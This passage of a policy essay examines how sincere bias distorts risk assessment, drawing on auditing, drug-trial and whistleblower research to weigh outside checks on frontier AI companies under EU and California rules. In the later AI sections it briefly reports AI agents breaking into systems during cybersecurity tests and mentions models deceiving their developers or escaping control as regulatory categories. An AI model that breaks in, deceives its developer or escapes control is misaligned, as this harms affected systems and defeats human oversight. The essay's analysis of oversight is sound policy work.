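Cain and Banker (2020) argue in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* that the experiments most favourable to disclosure make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying. A sincere person's bias is harder to spot. If a hospital manager hears that the engineer who estimated a 0.7% risk also built the software, the manager still won't know whether to raise the estimate to 1% or to 5%.

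### Listing the weaknesses of your own case

People can sometimes correct their own judgement if they have to argue against it. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) had 49 pairs of business students play the two sides of the motorcycle lawsuit from their earlier work on self-serving bias. Before predicting the judge's award and negotiating, half the students read that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case, and then had to list weaknesses in theirs.

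Nine of the 26 pairs who did not make lists (35%) failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs who made them (4%). The gap between the two sides' predictions of the judge's award shrank from about $21,800 to $4,700, small enough to be due to chance. In earlier research, Babcock and colleagues had told people about the bias without asking for a list, and the warning made no difference. Participants expected the other side to be biased but thought they themselves were immune.

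Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, tested the method on 468 students at 12 American law schools. Listing weaknesses reduced bias in the students' predictions of what a court would award, but not in their views of what settlement would be fair. If the same is true of engineers, listing weaknesses might reduce bias in their risk estimates without changing how much risk they think is fair to impose.

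Stark and Milyavsky also report that other researchers tried the method on practising lawyers with real cases and found no benefit. Those researchers thought the lawyers might have resisted it because they had more invested in the outcome. People who have spent years on a technology and hope it will save lives are also heavily invested, which seriously limits the method's use for them, so a company should probably have somebody else write the list, or at least add to it.

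Writing such a list takes only a few minutes, so it may be worth trying even if it often fails. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest a similar exercise for AI developers, in which teams must document several possible risks before choosing which safety measures to work on. They call for research on whether such remedies work in AI development.

### Explaining a decision to someone whose views you don't know

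The psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). In most of them, participants expected to justify their judgements to another person. This expectation made them think more critically about their own reasoning only if they had it before forming an opinion and didn't know which answer the other person wanted. It also helped if that person was well informed, cared about accuracy, and asked how they had reached the decision rather than how it turned out.

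When people know what their audience wants to hear, they tend to shift their views towards it. An engineer who has to explain her assessment of the software to a manager eager to launch may therefore judge it more favourably. If she has already recommended the launch, having to explain may lead her to defend the recommendation instead of reconsidering it.

In an experiment Tetlock published in 1983, people read the evidence from a criminal case in different orders. They normally gave too much weight to whatever they read first. People who knew beforehand that they would have to justify their verdict didn't make this mistake, but telling people after they had read the evidence didn't help. This resembles Babcock's finding that people were less biased if they learned which side they were on only after reading the case. In both experiments, preventing bias while people were taking in the evidence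 seems to have been easier than removing it afterwards.

The evidence for accountability is moderately strong. Many experiments support it, but most used students and lasted less than an hour. Lerner and Tetlock also found that accountability can make some errors worse. For example, people who want to show they have considered everything may give too much weight to irrelevant details.

To apply this research, a company could tell the engineer before testing starts that she will have to explain every failure she excludes. The reviewer should have no deadline to meet and should not reveal an opinion on whether to launch. But reviewers within a company usually depend on the same managers and product as the people they review, so they may be unable to seem neutral.

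### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in India, that stopped companies from choosing and paying their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator for two years and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

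Since 1996, Gujarat had required certain highly polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and could lose their certificates for filing false reports. But the plants chose and paid them, so an auditor who reported too much pollution risked losing the plant's business. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. Some auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported.

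The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities. About half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers made these changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
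- In the second year, the researchers paid auditors according to how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the researchers also had staff take repeat readings at some plants under the old system. Compared with these repeat readings, 29% of the auditors' readings there falsely showed that a plant met the legal limit, and a suspicious number were just below it.

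Under the new system, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to report a false pass, a fall of about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the new system improved auditors' behavior rather than only replacing dishonest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for plants far above the limit. The audits would probably have reduced pollution less if the regulator had been unable or unwilling to punish plants.

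Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They think the changes reinforced one another. An auditor whose readings weren't repeated could keep the higher fee and still invent the numbers, and a plant that wasn't randomly assigned an auditor could look for a more lenient one. Other evidence from the study suggests that paying auditors for accuracy in the second year helped, but the researchers did not randomize which auditors were paid that way.

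The new audits cost about 21,000 rupees more each, and the repeat readings added to the expense. More checking is not always worth the money. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, found that more frequent inspections had little effect on average pollution. The regulator already tended to inspect the worst offenders, so many of the extra visits went to plants it was unlikely to punish.

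The Gujarat experiment mainly shows how to reduce dishonesty caused by a conflict of interest. An auditor who invents a reading knows it is false, whereas an engineer who explains away a failed trial may believe her explanation. An outside assessor should help with both problems, since someone with no stake in the product has less reason to explain away its failures. But a randomly assigned assessor might still share the engineer's hopes. If everyone qualified to assess pump software joined the field to prevent dosing errors, random assignment won't remove their shared bias. The organisation would then need some assessors from other fields, or from hospitals that had suffered from faulty software.

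### Fixing the test in advance

A drug trial usually measures several things, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If researchers can decide afterwards which result counts most, they may choose one that makes the drug look good. A useless drug normally has about a 2.5% chance of seeming to show a significant benefit on any given result. With ten unrelated results, the chance that at least one will seem to show a benefit is about 22%.

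Registration makes this harder because researchers must publicly name their main outcome before they have results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. None of the trials published before 2000 had been registered in advance, while all the later ones had.

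| | Published before 2000, not registered | Published from 2000, registered |
|---|---|---|
| Showed a benefit on the main outcome | 17 of 30 (57%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Showed no clear effect | 12 | 22 |
| Showed harm | 1 | 1 |

Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, nearly half of the trials could have reported success, close to the earlier 57%.

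Researchers used placebos in about 60% of the trials in both periods, so the change did not come from dropping placebo comparisons. Industry influence doesn't explain it either, because companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, and that support would normally be expected to produce more favourable results.

But other things also changed around 2000. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, so a new drug had less room to help. The institute also became more involved in designing and running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't show that registration caused the change. Of the 30 earlier trials, 23 had a main outcome named in the published article. Even if the other seven all showed a benefit, so did 10 of those 23 (43%), far above the later 8%. Either researchers in some of those 23 trials chose the main outcome after seeing the results, or something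 besides registration made a difference.

In 2021 Anne Scheel and colleagues reported a similar pattern in psychology, comparing studies from the same period. They found that 96% of ordinary articles supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports, whose plans reviewers had approved in advance. This isn't proof either, because researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, but selective reporting would explain both findings.

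These results apply to well-meaning people because the heart researchers were using public money to try to prevent disease. They may have sincerely believed that the outcome they emphasised was the most informative. Specifying the test in advance limits such self-deception as well as fraud.

The drug-pump engineer could commit in advance to 300 trials, a 1% limit and written rules for when a trial doesn't count. She could then discard a failure only for a reason she had accepted before seeing the result. But people can bias the plan too. Merck's preset cut-off date for counting heart attacks made Vioxx look safer. Somebody independent should therefore approve the plan, and the company should have to explain any later change to it.

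Registration takes little effort, but it can make people slow to respond to surprises. If the pump develops a new kind of fault during testing, the engineer should investigate it even though it wasn't in the plan. The company can let her add tests but not remove the ones she promised.

### Approval before sale

Drug regulation goes further than registration, because a company has to convince the regulator before it can sell a drug. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide by repeatedly asking for better evidence of its safety. Doctors in other countries were already prescribing it, and it caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. Kelsey's caution kept it off the general American market, though some patients received samples from their doctors.

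This case shows what an independent reviewer can prevent, but not the average effect of approval. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved shortly before an FDA deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and drugs approved at the last minute may have been harder cases. Still, the finding suggests that a reviewer needs enough time as well as independence.

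Approval requirements can also delay useful products. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, the United States began requiring companies to prove that new drugs worked. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the rule had more than halved the number of new drugs without clearly making them more effective. Other economists attributed some of the fall to other causes. The FDA did not approve propranolol for high blood pressure until 1976, years after British doctors had begun using it for that purpose.

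Regulators can be biased too. Newspapers may blame them for approving a drug that kills people, but rarely for delaying one that would have saved lives. A regulator who delays the pump software should therefore also have to estimate how many dosing errors will happen during the delay.

An approval process can miss dangers even when it takes years. The FDA approved Vioxx before the trials that revealed its risk to the heart had finished. Regulators also need the power to demand more research after a product goes on sale and to withdraw it.

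### Liability

Liability makes companies pay for harm they cause, which gives them a reason to look for danger without waiting for a regulator. In *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (2022), Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied American states that had limited how much injured patients could win in malpractice cases, and found that preventable harm to hospital patients rose afterward. This is some evidence that the threat of being sued makes hospitals more careful, although states did not impose the limits at random.

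The economists Daniel Kessler and Mark McClellan measured one cost of the threat of malpractice suits in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?* (1996). When states reduced doctors' liability, hospital spending on elderly heart patients fell by 5% to 9%, with no substantial rise in deaths or complications. Some of the earlier spending had apparently protected doctors from lawsuits without helping patients. Liability can also drive useful products from the market. In the 1980s, several companies stopped making the whooping cough vaccine for Americans after a wave of lawsuits, and Congress set up a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines.

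Bias also weakens the threat of having to pay for harm, which deters people only if they expect the harm to happen. The engineer's estimate of 0.7% made launching the pump software look cheaper than delaying it under Learned Hand's formula, although the company should have expected injuries costing $5 million.

Compulsory insurance could help by adding an outside estimate of the risk. An insurer that thought the risk was 5% would charge more than $5 million for cover, and the company would have to take that figure seriously even if it disagreed. But insurers need past accidents to estimate from, and a new technology may have none. Liability also deters less when the possible harm exceeds a company's assets, because the company can't pay more than it has.

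### Protecting people who report danger

Employees often see problems that regulators and insurers miss. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, more than the financial regulator did. But of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

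American law gives people a share of the money recovered when they expose fraud against the government, and such cases are common in health care because the government pays for so much of it. Employees uncovered 41% of the health care cases and 14% of cases in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage people to come forward.

Rewards and legal protection also have drawbacks. Companies must investigate mistaken or malicious complaints, and colleagues may speak less openly if they think someone will report an unfinished discussion. Someone hoping for a share of a large settlement may wait for the harm to grow before reporting it.

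Whistleblower protection works only if someone already knows or suspects that something is wrong. It might have helped a Merck employee who knew about the missing heart attacks, but it would do less in a team whose members all trust the same faulty simulator.

### Matching the check to the mistake

The drug-pump launch could go wrong in four ways, which need different checks. No study has compared these checks directly, so the table shows how the evidence applies to this example.

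| What the engineer does | Check most likely to help | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Explains away 13 of 15 failures | An assessor she neither chose nor pays reviews them | The assessor shares her hopes for the software |
| Raises the limit from 1% to 10% | The company fixes the limit before testing and needs outside approval to change it | The original limit was too loose |
| Runs ten trials instead of 300 | A regulator requires a minimum number of tests | The tests miss the dangerous fault |
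| Turns away a reviewer with hospital records | A regulator must approve the product before sale | The regulator lacks the expertise to use the records |

A company that fixes only the first problem might get an honest 5% risk estimate and launch anyway. Gujarat's plants reduced pollution because they expected the regulator to act on accurate reports. An assessor with no power to stop or delay a launch would have to rely on the company to respond responsibly to bad news.

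### Why publicity may not be enough

Moral licensing seemed to be stronger in the few experiments where people knew that someone was watching them. If that finding holds up, publishing more about a company's conduct might not keep it honest. A company that becomes known for caution might feel freer to take a risk in public, because people will give it the benefit of the doubt.

Publicity clearly helped in Sah and Loewenstein's experiments, where advisers turned down conflicts of interest that they would have had to disclose. But the audience in those experiments learned about one particular choice. They would have learned much less about the advice from hearing that an adviser had once given money to charity.

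The effect of reputation also depends on whose approval people want. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy studied advisers who had reputations to protect, again using jars of coins. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can make biased advice worse, and that it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Clients who want accurate advice can leave advisers who don't provide it. In Gujarat, competition had the opposite effect because the auditors' clients wanted to pass, so a reputation for leniency brought in business.

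Reviewers should therefore examine particular decisions rather than the general character of the people who make them. They could receive the pump's test results without the company's name and write down their own risk estimate before seeing the engineer's. They could also repeat some of the tests themselves.

Checking a random sample works well when there are many decisions. If inspectors repeat 20% of readings and an auditor falsifies five, they have a 67% chance of checking at least one of the false ones. But if a company launches only two products a year and inspectors review each with 20% probability, they have a 64% chance of reviewing neither. When launches are few and dangerous, inspectors should review every one, including those from companies with excellent reputations.

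## How far do AI companies face such checks today?

Frontier AI companies face more outside checks in December 2026 than they did two years ago, but they still choose most of their own assessors and set most of their own limits. The European Union has the strongest powers over them. California mainly makes companies publish what they do, and Congress is still considering national rules.

The EU's AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Companies can comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. The code has a chapter on the most serious risks, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Safety & Security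 Chapter*. In the United States, California's SB 53 (*Senate Bill No. 53*, 2025) applies in full to developers of the largest models with yearly revenue above $500 million.

| Feature that helped elsewhere | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor the company neither chooses nor pays | The Commission can appoint one, but the company normally appoints its own | Not required |
| Tests and limits fixed in advance | The company sets its own limits and must explain any change | The same, but the explanation can come 30 days after the change |
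| Power to stop a release | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None in SB 53 |
| Liability | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and product liability law | Fines of up to $1 million per violation, and ordinary lawsuits |
| Protection for staff who speak out | EU whistleblower law | Special protection for staff who manage safety risks |

### Who chooses and pays the assessor

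Companies that sign the EU code promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model before it goes on sale. The companies choose these evaluators themselves and explain their choice to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules. They can skip the outside evaluation if a new model is at least as safe as one that already counts as safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. The company itself judges whether the new model is as safe, and a team that wants to launch could easily persuade itself that it is.

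The evaluators get fairly good working conditions. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations, and companies promise to give them access, where appropriate, to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. These conditions should prevent some of the mistakes that come from running ten trials instead of 300.

According to Lawfare, the Commission can also order its own independent evaluations, with access to a model's source code. This comes closest to the experiment in Gujarat, where plants could neither choose nor pay their auditors. But the Commission doesn't have to use this power, and companies can launch a model without waiting for such an evaluation.

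SB 53 requires much less. A company must describe how it uses outside assessors and publish how much they helped assess each new model, but a company that used none could comply by saying so.

Two proposals in Washington would bring in outside evaluators nationwide. The FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Progress on AI legislation has been slow, and none of the 11 bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

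Under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would need no licence. AI companies could pay them if the payment was "not contingent on the evaluations' results" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The lawyer Charlie Bullock expects auditors to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" (cited in Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026).

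The evidence from Gujarat supports Bullock's worry, but it also suggests that a licence would not be enough, since auditors there were certified and still reported many false passes. A ban on paying for good results would not solve the problem either, because an AI evaluator that gets half its income from one company would still fear losing that company's future business.

A law on AI evaluators could instead copy the whole Gujarat package of assigned auditors, central payment and repeat tests.

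### What voluntary reviewers can see

Some outsiders already assess frontier models without any law requiring it. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tests models by agreement with the companies. The government funds it, so it doesn't depend on the companies for money. Its tests have contradicted a company's account, as they did with Claude Mythos 5. But if a company refuses to cooperate, the institute can't make it hand over a model or delay a launch.

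METR, which reviews Anthropic's risk reports, says it doesn't accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but its access to information is limited. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examines what Anthropic wrote in February 2026 about the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR had tested several Claude models itself to estimate how long a software task they could complete. To learn what was happening inside Anthropic, it relied on a document the company had prepared, which included an internal review of the report, "some results" of monitoring for signs of faster research, and the questions from a staff survey.

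METR could judge whether this evidence supported Anthropic's conclusion, but it had no way to know what other results the company had. The academic listed first on Merck's ADVANTAGE paper also relied on data the company gave him. Nothing suggests that Anthropic hid anything from METR, but someone who sincerely believes a model is safe may, without noticing, choose to share results that favour that belief.

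Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of the company's own risk teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices, monitor key measurements and report incidents. If they can look for evidence without asking for each document, they should be much harder to mislead by accident. But the company would still choose whom to admit and could end the arrangement.

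AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI companies, has proposed grading audits by how much assurance they provide. At the lowest grade, auditors spend a limited time reviewing mostly what the company shows them. At the highest, they monitor the company continuously and can detect deliberate deception. A company can truthfully call either kind of audit independent, so the grades would help the public tell them apart.

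### Limits that companies can move

Under the EU code, companies divide each serious risk into measurable levels and say which they consider acceptable. They must leave a safety margin and finish the framework that sets out these levels at least two weeks before the model goes on sale. If they change the framework later, they must record how and why, and send the new version to the AI Office.

SB 53 also lets a company set its own limits, but a company that breaks its own framework can be fined. It can avoid the fine by changing the framework first, which requires no outside approval, and it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. In the drug-pump example, the company could raise its limit from 1% to 10%, launch the software and explain the change a few weeks later. The public would at least find out, which is an improvement on a drug trial whose researchers could switch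 the main outcome without telling anyone.

Good intentions appear in both sets of rules. SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Sincerity alone is not a defence because both conditions must hold. An engineer who honestly reported a 0.7% risk after explaining away 13 failures would also have to show that her reasons were good. The English court in *Vaughan v Menlove* treated the farmer with the haystack similarly.

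The EU code is more lenient. A company normally has to give the AI Office its full safety report by the time a model goes on sale, but the company can have up to 15 more working days if the office thinks it is acting in good faith. It must still explain immediately why it considers the risk acceptable. The extension excuses a later check because of the company's intentions, and it would help a sincere but biased company as much as a sincere and accurate one.

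Both sets of rules also use computing power to decide which models they cover. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. On 4 December 2026, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year had used less, including some that advanced the state of the art. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he also said the threshold had left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside the rules. A commenter in the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that Anthropic's largest models may still have exceeded the threshold.

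Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10^25, a change it expects would affect it more than most of its rivals. This is some evidence that the company doesn't only support rules that suit it. The EU already uses 10^25 as a guide, but the experts who led the drafting of its code warned that hundreds of models could pass that level within a few years, whereas they had written the rules for about 5 to 15 companies.

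OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that companies adopt common limits, based partly on how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures. But he pointed out that the measure doesn't cover the second stage of training, when models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. A company could make a model much more capable in that stage without moving closer to the limit. Common limits would be harder for one company to loosen quietly, but each company would still be measuring its own models.

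### Who can stop a release

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, require companies to reduce risks, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" the "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers in reserve.

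Talking first makes sense if a company has made an honest mistake, because officials can point it out without a legal fight. It may work less well if the company has convinced itself that the risk is low and expects no penalty for keeping that estimate. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cut their pollution most, probably because they faced the harshest penalties. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, after their AI agents' break-ins during tests. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research, which could mean it doesn't cover such tests.

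California has no comparable power under SB 53. Companies must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most kinds of incident count only if somebody is killed or injured, or if the harm is catastrophic. Another kind involves a model that deceives its own developer. The break-ins during this year's cybersecurity tests would therefore probably not have counted. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, resembles SB 53 but gives companies only 72 hours to report incidents and creates a state office to oversee them.

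Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would let the federal government block a model, but only in narrow circumstances. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve either more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court.

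The word "imminent" could exclude many serious risks. If a model had a 5% chance of causing a disaster at some point in its first year, most people would want somebody to be able to stop it. But a court might decide that the disaster wasn't imminent, because it was unlikely and had no particular date.

Nathan Calvin, the safety advocate who had criticised Anthropic's broken promises, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim reports two of his objections. The draft would require the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm from leaving the model on sale. It would also override some state laws, including California's and New York's, and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin therefore thinks the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is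 now.

Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. Hashim also says the draft has better rules than the FRONTIER Act on security and on models that escape containment.

Commercial interest is one explanation for the draft. Anthropic may also distrust the government, since Hashim describes the company as the target of "a capricious executive branch". Officials can be biased too, and a court can correct them. Or people at Anthropic may believe they will judge the danger better than any official. The draft doesn't show which reason mattered most, but only the last would be an example of good intentions weakening a check.

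### What a company would have to pay

SB 53's largest fine is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can sue for it. For the smallest company that the full law covers, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of annual revenue, is 15 times as much for the same company, and the gap widens as the company grows. The EU can also fine a company just for refusing a request for information, The Next Web reports.

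These fines punish companies for breaking safety rules, whereas people injured by an AI system mostly have to rely on older kinds of lawsuit. In California, a company can no longer argue in its defence that the AI acted on its own. From 9 December 2026, new EU rules will let people claim compensation for injuries from defective software, including AI, without proving that anyone was careless, so a company's good intentions will be no defence. But neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires companies to insure against a disaster that would cost more than they own.

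### Staff who speak out

SB 53 protects employees from retaliation for reporting their company if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers, or colleagues with the power to investigate. Large companies must also provide an anonymous channel for reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share reports with directors every quarter.

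However, these protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models, as Jacob Coxon did, might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect such a researcher for reporting a violation, but much of what worries people at AI companies is legal. SB 53's list of those to whom employees can report also doesn't include journalists.

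The experts who led the drafting of the EU code complained of gaps in legal protection for whistleblowers and asked the AI Office to create its own reporting channel. The office opened one in November 2025, and EU whistleblower law has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026. The code itself mentions not retaliating against staff as just one example of a healthy attitude to risk.

### Boards and trusts

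Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust to protect its mission from pressure to make money. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and can choose some of its directors. Under the original plan, they would eventually choose a majority. Critics doubt that the trust has much influence over important decisions. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic described the arrangement as an experiment and this override as a safeguard in case the trust failed.

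The trust has mattered more since Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. If the company delays a model, investors can now push down the share price within minutes, and employees who own shares lose money too. The company's current pause on general releases could be an early test of whether the trustees would defend an expensive delay.

Trustees who own no shares protect well against financial conflicts of interest but less well against a mission halo, because existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company and will naturally look for people who believe in its mission. A trust could guard against this by including a few people who doubt that Anthropic makes the world safer.

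OpenAI's history shows that legal power over a company may not be enough to check it. In November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within five days. In October 2025, the non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation. It appoints the company's directors, and its safety committee can halt a release.

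Critics objected that almost the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, so the Foundation would largely be supervising itself. OpenAI answered that the non-profit remained in control and would have far more money for charity. At the time, the Foundation owned about a quarter of the company and planned to spend $25 billion, partly on curing diseases. Because that aim is worthy, it gives the people who can stop a release a moral reason to want the company to grow, in addition to the financial one.

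The EU code suggests a more modest arrangement, in which the executive who monitors risk doesn't also run research or products. This fits Lerner and Tetlock's finding that people think more critically when they expect to answer to someone whose view they don't know. Separating the roles would help only if the chief executive's view didn't decide the outcome.

### The case against stronger checks

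Few people outside the companies know enough to assess frontier models. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, reports that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that assessors work inconsistently because technical standards are lacking. The Forum has an interest in the matter, since its members would face any stronger checks, but independent experts agree that qualified assessors are scarce. The people who led the drafting of the EU code wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, and praised the UK institute for hiring from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

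Research on accountability partly supports this objection, because explaining a decision helps most when the listener is well informed. An unskilled assessor might approve anything that looked technical. But the shortage of skilled assessors is a reason to train and pay more of them, and meanwhile a regulator can assign the few it has to the riskiest models. Hiring assessors from AI companies solves the shortage but makes them somewhat less independent, since they may share their former colleagues' assumptions or hope to return.

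That could lead to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Companies can also influence the rules before an agency exists, as Anthropic has tried to do with its draft. The Gujarat experiment offers some reassurance, because the new system made existing auditors more honest without replacing them with people from outside the industry. But the regulator there was willing to use the auditors' findings, so the experiment doesn't show how to fix a regulator that is unwilling to use them.

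Checks can also delay a model's release. An evaluation of 20 working days takes four weeks, which is a long time if the model would help doctors or repair security flaws. But drug approval takes years, and an AI company can do some of the evaluation work while it finishes the model. In drug approval, hurried reviews were followed by more safety problems, while slow ones kept useful drugs from patients.

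Foreign competition is the objection that existing research addresses least. If stricter checks slow down American companies, a less careful developer elsewhere might take the lead. This is the replaceability argument applied to a whole country. The EU avoids part of the problem by applying its rules to everyone who sells there, but those rules don't cover companies that sell only elsewhere. In Gujarat, plants with stricter audits cut their pollution while other plants kept the old system, so a check can work without covering everyone. But those plants were not competing to be first with a technology that might give the winner a lasting advantage.
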